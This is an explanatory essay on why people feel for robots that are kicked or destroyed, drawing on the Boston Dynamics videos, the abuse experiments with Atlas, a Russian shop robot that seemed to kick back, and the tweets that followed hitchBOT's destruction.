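# Public Empathy for Mistreated Robots: Concern for the Robot or for Human Character?

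## Why people might mind when a robot is mistreated

Robot abuse is treatment of a robot that would count as violence or cruelty if done to a person or an animal. The term does not imply that the robot is harmed. People kick robots, knock them over and tear parts off them, sometimes to test them and sometimes for fun, and videos of this have spread widely online. Many viewers feel sorry for the robot, including viewers who say it feels nothing.

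In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded viewers' reactions to robots being mistreated. They showed each of 201 people recruited online one of three clips, about 35 seconds long. In two of the clips, people laugh at a two-legged or humanoid robot and kick and push it until it stumbles and falls. One viewer wrote afterwards, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." People normally sympathize with things that can suffer. If this viewer is right about the robot, the bad feeling may be about something else, perhaps the people doing the kicking, or about nothing at all, like the lurch in the stomach when a film camera tips over a cliff edge. The viewer may also half doubt that the robot has no feelings.

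### Who can be wronged

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a cat has moral status, and that there is a reason not to burn it even if it has no owner and nobody will ever find out. A suitcase has no moral status, so someone who slashes one may wrong the traveller who packed it but not the suitcase itself.

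Philosophers disagree about what confers moral status. In arguments over robots, the usual candidate is sentience, which the philosopher Tobias Flattery defines in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* as the capacity for conscious experiences of pleasure and pain. A dog feels pain when someone steps on its paw, whereas a smoke alarm feels nothing when it shrieks. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, argue instead that a being's status comes from its relationships with others rather than its inner properties, so for them a robot's lack of feeling would not settle whether it has moral status.

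A direct duty is owed to the being that one treats well or badly, as most people understand the duty not to kick a dog. An indirect duty concerns how one treats a thing or an animal but is owed to somebody else, as a driver's duty not to scratch a parked car is owed to the car's owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* uses "indirect theories" for views that animals deserve concern only through their relation to human beings. Kant held such a view because he thought cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other. A person can therefore sincerely object to the kicking of a robot while denying that it has any moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns against inferring that a being has moral status from the wrongness of mistreating it, since an act may be very wrong, and there may be good reasons to treat a being as if it had moral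 status, even when all those reasons concern other beings.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when a driver calls a car stubborn because it will not start. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* distinguishes a physical sense of the word, how human a thing looks, from a mental sense, whether an observer attributes a mind to it. A shop mannequin looks human, but nobody thinks it has a mind. A robot vacuum cleaner is a flat disc, but some owners name it and worry when it gets stuck. Experimenters often vary a robot's shape in the hope that people will attribute a mind to it, but they may not.

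Mind perception is the extent to which an observer thinks something has a mind. Psychologists usually measure it on two scales: experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger or fear, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. Parents credit a newborn with a great deal of experience and hardly any agency. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* summarises earlier research which found that people, by contrast, ascribe moderate agency and little experience to robots.

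### Computers as social actors

Long before videos of kicked robots appeared, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues noticed that people follow social rules with machines that clearly don't need them. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people did this "mindlessly", for instance by applying gender stereotypes to computers. This finding is known as "computers are social actors". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) still presents it as a foundation of the field, with the same proviso that users know they are dealing with a machine when they follow these norms.

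The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested politeness. People tend to give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Nass's team had a desktop computer teach students some facts, test them and then praise its own teaching. Of the students compared here, half rated the computer at its own keyboard and half at an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 at the same computer and 4.5 at the other one, even though the computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Reeves and Nass later suggested an evolutionary reason, that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly people, gave off rich social signals, so the mind reacts to the signal first and any disbelief takes effort.

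Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people show the effect with new technology and that it wears off, and expects the same to happen with today's robots and chatbots. If so, pity for a kicked robot would fade as people got used to living with robots. But the two results may differ for other reasons. Participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data, and been polite to both. The original study had only ten people in each group, so its large difference may partly have been luck.

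The replication counts against the strongest version of the claim, that everyone always responds socially to any medium. It has less bearing on a robot that staggers sideways and scrambles to stay upright, because the experimenters had deliberately removed cues like these from their computer. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a proposal by Lombard and Xu that fits this reading. It holds that strong and plentiful social cues set off spontaneous, "mindless" anthropomorphism, whereas with few cues people have to consciously project human qualities onto the thing.

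### Four explanations

Suppose a man kicks a four-legged robot around his garden, and a neighbour watching over the fence is bothered by it. The scene resembles a 2015 video from the robot maker Boston Dynamics in which an employee kicks a robot dog, except that the man has no engineering purpose. There are four possible explanations for the neighbour's reaction, and they differ on which changes to the scene should make the neighbour mind more or less.

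On the **welfare explanation**, the neighbour at least partly believes that the robot can be harmed. Concern should then depend on the mind the neighbour credits to the robot, with experience mattering more than agency. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* describes a well-known survey by Gray and colleagues in which people's distress at the thought of harming a character was more closely related to the experience they credited to it than to its agency. Convincing the neighbour that the robot cannot feel pain should therefore calm them down.

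The test is harder to interpret than it sounds, because harming a robot can also change how much of a mind people think it has. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, had people read about a robot called George. Some read that George's caretaker stabbed a scalpel into its sensors, others that he oiled its circuits. Those who read about the stabbing rated George's capacity for pain slightly higher, though on average they still denied that it could feel any. So a study that finds concern and perceived mind rising together does not show which one caused the other.

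On the **cruel habits explanation**, the neighbour thinks that kicking the robot will make the man crueller to people or animals. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020), who uses it in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* for the argument that mistreating robots is wrong because it leads to mistreatment of people or animals. One viewer whom Yang and colleagues questioned said that "we should not train people to depersonalize". If this explanation is right, concern should grow with the expected harm to others, for example if the man kicks the robot every evening or has a small child. It should nearly vanish in a neighbour who is sure that violent video games do not make players violent, since, as Sparrow points out, the arguments about robots and games need the same kind of premise. People may object because they believe this premise, even if it is false.

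On the **character explanation**, the neighbour objects to what the kicking shows about the man, regardless of its consequences. Sparrow prefers this account of what is actually wrong: only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, and that is already a reason to criticise the act. If this is right, the neighbour's reaction should depend on the kicker's motive and enjoyment. The neighbour should mind far less if an engineer delivers an identical kick to test the robot's balance and takes no pleasure in it. If the man laughs, the neighbour should mind a good deal, even after learning that he has never hurt anyone and never will.

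The last two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary talk. When people say that someone who would bully a robot would bully a child, they may mean that bullying robots leads to bullying children, or that the same cruel disposition causes both, in which case taking away the robot would protect nobody. Researchers can't tell which explanation the remark supports unless the questionnaire includes a follow-up question.

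On the **automatic response explanation**, the robot's stagger and scrambling legs trigger the neighbour's sympathy even though the neighbour doesn't believe the robot warrants it. Because lifelike cues alone should be enough, the neighbour should feel much the same pang if the robot trips over a garden hose with nobody to blame, and little if the man kicks a plain box on wheels that just stops. On reflection, the neighbour should also see the feeling as irrational, as one viewer did after watching someone tear the legs off a six-legged robot, writing "I did irrationally feel bad for it". Concern for robots should fade with time to think, just as people in research cited by Wieringa and colleagues saw fewer victims in apparently harmless wrongdoing when they had time to think than when they had to answer fast.

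Flattery argues that people's moral reactions depend mainly on the behaviour they see and much less on their considered beliefs about sentience. He also objects to researchers who infer from a person's empathy towards a robot that the person must, to some extent, think it is alive. That inference assumes the welfare explanation from the start.

### Property and affection

Real incidents usually give people two further reasons to object, neither specific to robots. First, the robot may belong to someone, so breaking it is vandalism. Some viewers of the dismembered six-legged robot objected only on these grounds. One thought its destruction wasteful and disrespectful to property, and another remarked that property law already protects robots. Second, people may be fond of the robot. Flattery mentions soldiers who want their damaged service robot repaired rather than replaced. Anyone who smashed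 it would hurt them, much as a burglar would hurt someone by throwing away their grandmother's worthless ring.

People might object to a robot's mistreatment because it wrongs someone else, such as the robot's builder, and an experimenter can test this by changing the story. In the first version of the story about George, the caretaker stabs the robot because he envies its builder. For a second experiment, Wieringa and colleagues made the caretaker himself the builder, who stabs the robot because he is bored with its upkeep. Readers still judged the stabbing wrong, rating it 2.72 on average, compared with 2.33 for the first version, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). The small difference is hard to interpret because the experiments had different participants and other details of the story also changed, but most of the disapproval evidently did not depend on a wronged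 builder. Sparrow similarly imagines a man who beats a realistic robot dog that he bought for the purpose, and expects most people to find this reprehensible.

### Feeling, judging and refusing

The four explanations can all be true, since different people may object for different reasons and one person may have several. One explanation can also depend on another. Flattery's version of the cruel habits argument depends on people having an automatic sympathy for robots, because the danger is that those who keep suppressing it will wear it down and then have less sympathy for human beings. People may also feel sympathy first and find a reason for it afterwards. Someone embarrassed to feel sorry for a machine might well criticize the character of the person kicking it instead, because that sounds more sensible.

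What a study can show depends on whether it measures feeling bad, judging an act wrong or refusing to do it. One viewer of the six-legged robot called its treatment "morally acceptable" but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." The automatic response explanation is mainly about feelings, so it is compatible with feeling bad without judging the act wrong. The character explanation is about judgments, so it allows for a person who feels nothing for the robot but thinks very badly of the man mistreating it.

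Different measures of the same feeling can disagree. Yang and colleagues asked viewers how angry they were and also used software to read their faces through the webcam. Viewers reported about the same anger over the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) as over the humanoid (4.12), but the software counted an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per viewer for the two-legged robot and 0.06 for the humanoid. Automated readings of faces are imprecise, and self-reports have problems too. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) raises the problem that people who respond socially to machines are unaware of doing so, which means that direct questions about a robot's moral standing may miss changes in how they treat it.

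Behavioural tests avoid that difficulty, but their results are also hard to interpret. An experimenter can ask someone to smash a robot with a hammer and time the hesitation. A long pause looks like a moral scruple, but people also hesitate because the equipment is expensive or because they suspect a trick. Others may go ahead while feeling awful, because a researcher has told them to and refusing seems rude.

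## The kicked Boston Dynamics robots

On 9 February 2015 Boston Dynamics, which Google then owned, put a video called "Introducing Spot" on YouTube. Spot is a four-legged robot that weighs about 72 kilograms and has spinning sensors where a dog's head would be. Early in the video it walks down an office corridor until a man steps out and kicks it in the side. It staggers, regains its footing, and walks on. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* described several employees kicking the robot and "gleefully smiling" while it caught its balance. Spot also climbs stairs and rocky hills in the video. The reporter Altatis soon counted more than three million views.

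The kicks tested the robots' balance. A legged robot has to keep moving its feet to stay upright, and a sudden blow from the side shows whether it can detect the tilt and put a leg down somewhere new before it falls. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told CNN that this was "quite an impressive test", because a robot like that usually falls over when someone kicks it.

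Boston Dynamics had filmed such tests before. Woollaston (2015) mentions a 2008 video in which employees kicked BigDog, a larger four-legged robot. VICE's *People Can’t Stop Kicking Robots* called the kick a "signature move" and noted that the company had also swung a wrecking ball at one of its machines. VICE guessed that the kicks were partly a stress test and partly showing off, but got no reply from the company.

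In later videos, an employee used a hockey stick to push Atlas, a two-legged humanoid robot, and to knock a box out of its grip. The company wanted to show that Atlas could track a moving box and pick it up again. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) reports that many viewers saw this as abusive teasing.

### What viewers objected to

*I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) quotes two comments posted on Twitter within days of the Spot video. One user told the company to "stop kicking those poor robots what did they ever do to you?!" Another wrote, "I actually felt sorry for this one when it was kicked", and added that it looked "so dog-like". A Reddit user quoted by CNNMoney knew that Spot was not sentient but expected to feel "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". Other people saw no problem, and one sceptic in Woollaston's article asked, "Is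 it cruel to kick a hammer?"

Of these comments, only the plea to stop kicking "those poor robots" seems to fit the welfare explanation, since it describes the robots as innocent victims. Even that may be a joke. The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* (2015) called the general response "yowls of not-so-serious outrage", whereas Küster and colleagues wrote that viewers were outraged.

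The automatic response explanation fits the other two sympathetic comments better. The Twitter user who felt sorry for Spot mentioned its resemblance to a dog, and the Reddit user expected to feel guilty despite denying the belief that would make sense of the guilt. The Independent's *Robot dog* attributed a moment when Spot "seems to cower" to both projection and the mechanisms that keep the robot upright. Lowering the body after a blow makes a four-legged machine steadier, and frightened dogs also crouch, so the balance system may accidentally produce a movement that people read as fear.

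Reporters also asked the animal rights group PETA, which said that it "won't lose sleep over this incident" and that kicking a robot is far better than kicking a real dog, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate". Altatis reported that PETA had "slammed" the video for apparently encouraging animal abuse, but the statement contains no such criticism. PETA did not suggest that Spot suffers or that anyone who kicks it will go on to kick a dog. Its remark comes closest to the character explanation, because PETA objected to the idea of the violence. But PETA did not criticise the employees, and "the idea" may just mean the picture of a kicked dog that the video brings to mind. Sparrow later used the Spot video to make the argument about character explicitly.

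Sharkey gave two of the explanations in his comments to CNN, which HotAir's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* reproduces. He said, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." By this standard, only the robot's welfare matters, and he evidently thought that Spot had none. But he also warned that if you treat something lifelike cruelly, "you are more likely to treat a living thing that way", which is the cruel habits argument.

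The two remarks conflict if taken literally. If kicking Spot made people more likely to kick dogs, that would be a good reason not to kick Spot, even if it feels no pain. Sharkey probably meant only that the kick does not wrong the robot, in which case there could still be an indirect duty not to be cruel to it. He gave CNN no evidence for the warning about habit. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) traces the same worry to Kant but says it often does not hold up in real life.

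### How typical were the comments?

Journalists and academics picked out these comments because they were striking, and people who comment on a video are not a fair sample of its viewers. Küster and colleagues tested reactions to the company's own footage more systematically. They recruited 160 people online and showed each one video. Some saw Spot or Atlas demonstrating a skill, such as opening a door. Others saw one of the two robots trying to do a task while a person interfered, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The rest saw a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

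Viewers thought the robots had almost no capacity for pain, rating Spot 1.75 and Atlas 1.50 on a seven-point scale. But those who saw a person mistreat Atlas thought it deserved more compassion and protection than did those who saw it left in peace. The welfare explanation does not easily account for this, since viewers were concerned for Atlas without believing that it felt pain. The two groups did not clearly differ in their responses to Spot, although viewers thought Spot had more of a mind than Atlas.

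The people who saw a robot mistreated also rated the human's behaviour from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"). The average rating was 3.13 for the treatment of Atlas and 3.91 for the treatment of Spot. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average viewer was close to neutral about what people did to Spot. The difference between the two robots was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers took the viewers' gender into account. Only 65 people gave moral ratings, and the clips with and without mistreatment also showed the robots doing different things. Still, given these ratings, it seems unlikely that most of the video's three million viewers were outraged.

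### The same abuse of a man and a robot

The 3.13 rating for hitting Atlas would be easier to interpret if we knew how people rate the same treatment of a person, but researchers can't hurt a volunteer to find out. In June 2019, the special-effects company Corridor Digital released a spoof of the Boston Dynamics videos in which men torment an Atlas robot until it turns on them. A human actor had played the robot in every scene, and the company had mapped a digital Atlas onto his recorded movements. It therefore had two versions of the same abuse, one with a man as the victim and one with a robot, and it gave both to Bartneck and Keijsers.

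Each version was cut into 16 clips. In 14 of them the men abuse the victim. Three contain only verbal abuse, such as "You are completely useless!", and the other 11 show taunting or violence. The men kick the victim in the back, spray paint in its face and finally shoot it. In the last two clips the victim fights back.

Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. That left 127 participants, of whom 59 watched the man and 68 watched the robot. After each clip, participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale running from "forbidden" and "unacceptable" through "discretionary" to "required". They also rated how violent and how abusive it was, and how much the person or robot intended harm.

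Abuse of the man received an average rating of 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). If people in general judged the two cases alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments.

Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that participants thought mistreating a robot was "as immoral as abusing a human". But a null result can't establish this, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from robot abuse being 0.1 points less acceptable to almost 0.4 points more acceptable. This makes a large gap very unlikely, such as the full point between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", but a modest one is still possible. With the 39 excluded people put back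 in, the averages were 2.41 for the man and 2.61 for the robot (p = 0.076). To show that the two judgments are the same, the researchers would have needed to set the smallest difference that matters and show that the true difference is smaller.

The design also made it harder to find a difference between responses to the robot and to the man. No participant saw both victims, so those who watched the robot may have judged the clips by a standard for treating robots, and those who watched the man by a standard for treating people. Both groups could choose "unacceptable" and mean very different things. If Bartneck and Keijsers had asked participants whether it is worse to shoot a man or a robot, presumably almost everyone would have said the man.

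The experiment also had no version in which the men shout at a filing cabinet and shoot it, so the ratings can't distinguish concern for the robot from disapproval of anyone who behaves this way towards anything. The experiment does show that people who watch a humanoid robot being abused, and aren't asked to compare it with a person, condemn the abuse quite strongly.

### When the robot fights back

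Participants did rate the man's retaliation as more acceptable than the robot's, with averages of 3.74 (close to "discretionary") and 2.99 (p = 0.003). The movements in the two clips were identical, but participants saw the robot's as more abusive, and this accounted statistically for the whole difference in acceptability.

Bartneck and Keijsers think this helps explain the ratings of the first 14 clips. They reason that if viewers condemned abusive behaviour as such, as the character explanation implies, viewers should have judged the same retaliation equally harshly whoever carried it out. Because viewers did not, the similar ratings for abuse of the man and of the robot more likely came from anthropomorphism.

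This argument is weak. The character explanation is about what people reveal about themselves when they mistreat a robot, so it doesn't predict how viewers will judge a robot that attacks people. Anthropomorphism seems to predict the wrong result, because viewers who saw the robot as humanlike enough to be wronged should have given it the same excuse of self-defence as the man. Bartneck and Keijsers gave participants a questionnaire about the victim's mind, which might have helped settle the matter, but they do not report how the answers related to the moral ratings.

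They offer several guesses about why viewers were harder on the robot. People may believe that robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves, much as many people think it is acceptable to own and kill animals but not to mistreat them. People may also expect robots to be more rational and less emotional than humans. Or they may find a violent robot frightening after seeing many films about machines rising up against their makers. If fear is the reason, the result is weak evidence of whether people think a robot can be wronged.

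### The shop in Saratov

Members of the public have also attacked robots without any engineering purpose. Roberts (2015), in *Drunk man arrested in latest outburst of anti-robot violence*, reported that a drunk 60-year-old had kicked and damaged a humanoid robot called Pepper in a SoftBank shop in Japan. By 2026 more shops displayed humanoid robots, and these could move much faster than Pepper. An electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, used one, which the staff called Syoma, to attract and advise customers.

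The fullest account of what happened to Syoma is *Robot u trgovini pokušao udariti kupca koji ga je gurnuo* (2026), from the Croatian daily Jutarnji list. On 31 August 2026 a man apparently offered the robot his hand and, when it did not respond, gave it a light push. Syoma then moved towards him with jerky leg movements that looked like attempts to kick him. One of its legs ended up on the counter, and it nearly fell over before two men got hold of it. Nobody was hurt. The shop released the security camera footage the next day, and Guevara (2026), in *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed*, reported more than nine million views on Instagram. The shop joked that Syoma was "undergoing an emotional reset" and that the customer had left with a mild scare "and perhaps a new iPhone".

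Syoma may not have been retaliating. Open Magazine's *Push a robot, get a kick?* (2026) pointed out that a humanoid robot has to reposition its legs quickly after a push, and that a leg coming forward at that moment looks like a kick. When Guevara wrote, the shop had not ruled out a malfunction, remote control or a publicity stunt. Jutarnji list reported that the manufacturer, model and control system were still unknown.

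Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, noted that the woman behind the counter hardly reacted, which made some viewers suspect that the shop had staged the scene. A month earlier, the Chinese report *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (新黄河, 2026) had traced another clip, of a humanoid robot supposedly attacking people in China, to an Indonesian marketing team, which admitted planning the scene.

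Viewers attributed a motive to Syoma, whatever moved its legs. One whom Guevara quoted wrote, "The customer pushed first, and it defended itself." Another, quoted in Ameesha S's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (2026), remarked that the robot "has its pride too, after all". The human shape probably encouraged this. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, said that a robot arm doing a dance move may just look cool, but people are more likely to draw wrong conclusions when a humanoid robot does the same move.

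These viewers granted Syoma a right to self-defence that Bartneck and Keijsers's participants seemed reluctant to grant Atlas. The two reactions may still be compatible, because the comments were mostly jokes, Syoma never hurt anyone, and a human shop assistant who kicked out at a customer after being pushed might have got even more support.

The comments these outlets quoted also contain very little pity. The man in Saratov had no engineering reason to push Syoma, yet people felt sorrier for Spot, which engineers kicked to test its balance. The automatic response explanation plausibly accounts for this, since Spot staggered like a hurt animal, whereas Syoma barely moved until it seemed to attack. But the push was also much gentler than the kicks, and the apparent counterattack gave viewers something funnier to talk about.

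### Kicking for a test

On the welfare explanation, the purpose of a kick should not change how sorry people feel for the robot. A good purpose might justify the harm, but the harm remains, just as a vet's injection still hurts the dog. Boston Dynamics has since added a disclaimer to its videos that the treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot". This would reassure someone who worries about the robot's welfare, but not someone who worries about what the kicking does to the employees or reveals about them.

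The purpose of the kicking matters most to the character explanation, since an engineer running a test is not being cruel unless he enjoys the kicking for its own sake. The employees' smiles may have bothered people for this reason, but the employees may only have been pleased that their robot stayed upright, and viewers of a short clip have to guess. The hockey stick video looks more like cruelty, because a playground bully would also knock a box away whenever someone reached for it.

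Sharkey's warning about habit concerned people who treat lifelike things "cruelly", so it may not apply to engineers running a test. Flattery's version of the argument, in which people wear down their sympathy by repeatedly suppressing it, may apply to engineers more than to anyone. An engineer who ignores sympathy for a robot several times a day gets much more practice at suppressing it than a drunk who kicks a shop robot once.

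If the sympathy is automatic, knowing that the kick is a test should do little to prevent it. The comments about Spot fit this, since some people felt sorry for the robot even though "Introducing Spot" was plainly a demonstration. The near-neutral moral ratings that Küster and colleagues collected are also compatible with it, but those viewers may have been lenient because they recognised a test. Bartneck and Keijsers's participants, who watched men torment a robot for no good reason, gave harsher ratings, but they also saw worse violence and used a differently worded scale. A cleaner experiment would show two groups the same kick and tell only one that the man was testing the robot's balance.

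## The destruction of hitchBOT

hitchBOT already had a name and tens of thousands of online followers when someone tore it apart in Philadelphia in 2015, whereas most people who felt sorry for Spot knew it only from a short video. Two Canadian communication researchers, David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, had built hitchBOT to find out how strangers would treat a robot that depended on them.

hitchBOT looked homemade on purpose. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *hitchBOT* describes a plastic bucket for a body, pool noodles for limbs, rubber gloves, Wellington boots, and a cake saver over the head, where an LED display showed a face. The robot was about the size of a kindergarten child. It could raise an arm to hitch a ride and hold a basic conversation, but it couldn't walk, so it relied on people to pick it up, sit it on its booster seat and drive it.

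In *hitchBOT*, Smith and Zeller (2017) compared the project to putting a message in a bottle and hoping a stranger will answer. They wanted to ask whether a robot could trust people, rather than the usual question of whether people can trust robots. They also thought people fear strangers more than the crime figures justify, and hoped the trip would start a public discussion about it.

### From Halifax to Philadelphia

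In the summer of 2014 hitchBOT crossed Canada from Halifax to Victoria in 26 days, without its creators. It took 18 lifts, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *hitchBOT*. People took it camping and to a wedding, and at a powwow on Manitoulin Island it received an Anishinaabe name meaning "Iron Woman". A second copy toured Germany in February 2015 and the Netherlands that June, where Smith and Zeller accompanied it.

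The second robot set off across the United States from Marblehead, Massachusetts, on 17 July 2015, with "San Francisco or Bust" written on its cake saver. While its creators were taking farewell photographs, its conversation program produced the sentence "I think I've changed my mind." The creators, who had installed the program themselves, later called this "spooky".

A week passed before anyone drove hitchBOT out of the area. People then took it to a baseball game in Boston and to Times Square in New York. Early on 1 August, somebody in Philadelphia tore off its arms, broke its legs, removed the electronics and left the rest. Smith and Zeller's *The Death and Lives of hitchBOT* (2017) adds that the head was missing, and nobody has found it since.

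Nobody has identified the culprit. hitchBOT's camera took a picture every 20 minutes but did not photograph the attacker. Jesse Wellens and Ed Bassmaster, two YouTube pranksters who were the last people seen with hitchBOT, released what looked like security footage of the attack, then admitted that they had staged the footage to fool the news media.

### Mourning, blame and jokes

Nextgov's *Out of the Mouths of Bots* collected headlines such as "Who Killed Hitchbot?" The Christian Science Monitor's *Fans demand justice for hitchBOT, 'killed' after only two weeks in US* (2015) quoted a fan who wrote "Bring hitchBOT's murderers to justice!" and the technology site Gizmodo, which blamed "scumbags in Philly". Others apologised to the robot on behalf of the human species, according to The World's *Web to stricken robot*. Smith and Zeller recall that adults and children cried, musicians and cartoonists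 paid tribute, and members of the public offered to help rebuild it.

Much of the anger was directed at Philadelphia. Wellens tweeted, "Of course Killadelphia Kills the Robot!" The Christian Science Monitor brought up the local football fans who threw snowballs at Santa Claus in 1968. Philadelphians were embarrassed, though a columnist at the local broadcaster WHYY told outsiders not to dare blame the city, and Zeller agreed that it could have happened anywhere. Some people found the destruction funny. One critic called hitchBOT "a big weakling who can't handle America", and the sportswriter Concepcion wrote in *Rest in Pieces, HitchBOT* that it had looked "like a pile of trash that someone left on a park bench".

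The creators said they had no interest in pressing charges or finding the vandals, and asked fans to "remember the good times". Zeller worried most about the children who had followed the robot, and her team planned to withhold its last photograph to spare them, according to Associated Press' *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly* (2015). She later told BBC News, in *Can you murder a robot?*, that the loss had hit the team harder than she would have expected.

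Fans also saw a tweet from hitchBOT's account that read, "My love for humans will never fade". A person wrote the account's tweets in the robot's voice, so followers heard about the destruction from a forgiving victim. Someone who answered "poor little hitchy" may have been sincerely upset, but was also playing along with a character that the team had performed for a year.

The playfulness has lasted. In October 2025 about 550 people came to the museum on Elfreth's Alley, the historic street near where the wreck lay, to build cardboard hitchBOTs and drink beer from the Human Robot Brewery. The idea began as an April Fool's post. One visitor told the local news site Billy Penn that Philadelphians wear the episode "with a badge of honor a little bit", but added that "we're sad that it happened". The museum planned a second event for October 2026, and Kariuki (2026), in *Elfreth's Alley Museum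 celebrates hitchBOT again*, reports hopes for an annual festival. A city would probably not remember the killing of a human hitchhiker, or even of a stray dog, in this way.

### Counting emotion words

The most systematic evidence about the reaction comes from Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*. Two of the five authors are hitchBOT's creators. They collected 188,082 tweets posted between May 2014 and November 2015 that mentioned the robot's account. After excluding plain retweets, duplicates, the robot's own tweets and anything not in English, French, German or Dutch, they had 63,632.

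They then scored individual words using two word lists with crowd-sourced ratings. One list marks whether a word is associated with each of eight emotions (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, trust, surprise and anticipation). "Shame", for instance, counts towards disgust. The other list gives each word a valence score from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). The researchers excluded very common words, the word "robot", and any word that was not on both lists. They then calculated the percentage of the remaining words associated with each emotion.

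The researchers first compared countries, sorting tweets by where hitchBOT was at the time. They dropped the Netherlands, which had only 211 tweets. The proportions were similar in the other three countries, and tweets from the Canadian trip had a larger share of positive words than those from the American trip. The researchers had expected the warmest tweets during the American trip because an earlier questionnaire had found Americans the most positive about robots.

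Some differences had little to do with attitudes to robots. Tweets from the German trip scored high on disgust largely because the translated word list counted *schade* as a disgusted word, though Germans were using it to mean "what a pity". Tweets from the American trip scored highest on sadness even before the attack, because hitchBOT had sat in Massachusetts for a week without a lift and people had tweeted their disappointment.

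The researchers then compared all the tweets from before the destruction with all those from after. The share of anger words was 4.7 times as large afterwards, that of disgust words 3.8 times and that of sadness words 3.6 times. Average valence fell from 0.67 to 0.55. Even trust words became slightly more common, partly because the method counted sarcasm such as "welcome to the city of brotherly love" as sincere.

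### Angry about what?

These numbers measure how the mood of the tweets changed, but not what people were angry or sad about. An angry tweet could be about the attacker, Philadelphia, the United States or the pranksters with their staged video (which may be why "fake" appears 216 times among the most negative words). Someone could be sad for the robot, for its creators, for a child who loved it, or because an enjoyable story had stopped halfway. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge they cannot be sure hitchBOT was the object of the emotion. Their American result illustrates the problem, because the sad words appeared when nobody had hurt the robot.

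Some of the change may not reflect emotion. The most common very negative word was "destroyed", with 3,061 uses, and people need a word like that to pass on the news whether or not they care. About 71% of the tweets were also posted after the destruction, many presumably by people who had just heard of hitchBOT, so the comparison is largely between different people rather than the same people before and after.

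Fraser and colleagues put more weight on the choice of words. People wrote "murder" 413 times, and "shame", "blame" and "wrong" were also common. The researchers conclude that the intensity of this language "seems incommensurate with an interpretation of the event as simple property damage". They do not think that people believed hitchBOT was alive, and point out that we call a battery dead without supposing that it ever lived. They describe their analyses as preliminary. *It was Tragic* (2025), a later study of how people respond to a robot's shutdown, reports without these cautions that people formed a strong emotional connection with hitchBOT and saw its destruction as morally wrong.

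The tweets that Fraser and colleagues quote challenge the welfare explanation more than their totals do. One person regretted the loss of a "long, successful experiment in trust" without attributing a mind to the robot. Another gave it a personality but approved of the attack, because hitchBOT "was a smug bastard and deserved to die". The second tweet is obviously a joke, and the researchers call their examples anecdotal. Still, they suggest that people can talk about a robot as a person without minding its destruction, and vice versa. Similarly, in an earlier study of online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, most users wrote about AIBO as if it had mental states, but only 12% expressed the view that it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated.

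### Property, attachment and trust

Fraser and colleagues considered hitchBOT a good case for studying public feeling because most of its followers would never meet it, so ownership did not complicate their reactions. But hitchBOT belonged to two researchers, and the attacker wrecked their work and took their equipment, which is enough to make the act wrong. The harm to the owners probably doesn't explain the demands for justice, since they had publicly waived their complaint, although some fans may have posted before they heard this.

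Attachment explains more of the grief. By the time of the attack, people had followed hitchBOT for months, and it still had a list of things to do, including "be sleepless in Seattle". Readers grieve when a novelist kills off a favourite character, even though they know the character never existed and so cannot have suffered. Followers of hitchBOT could grieve in the same way for the character and its unfinished journey.

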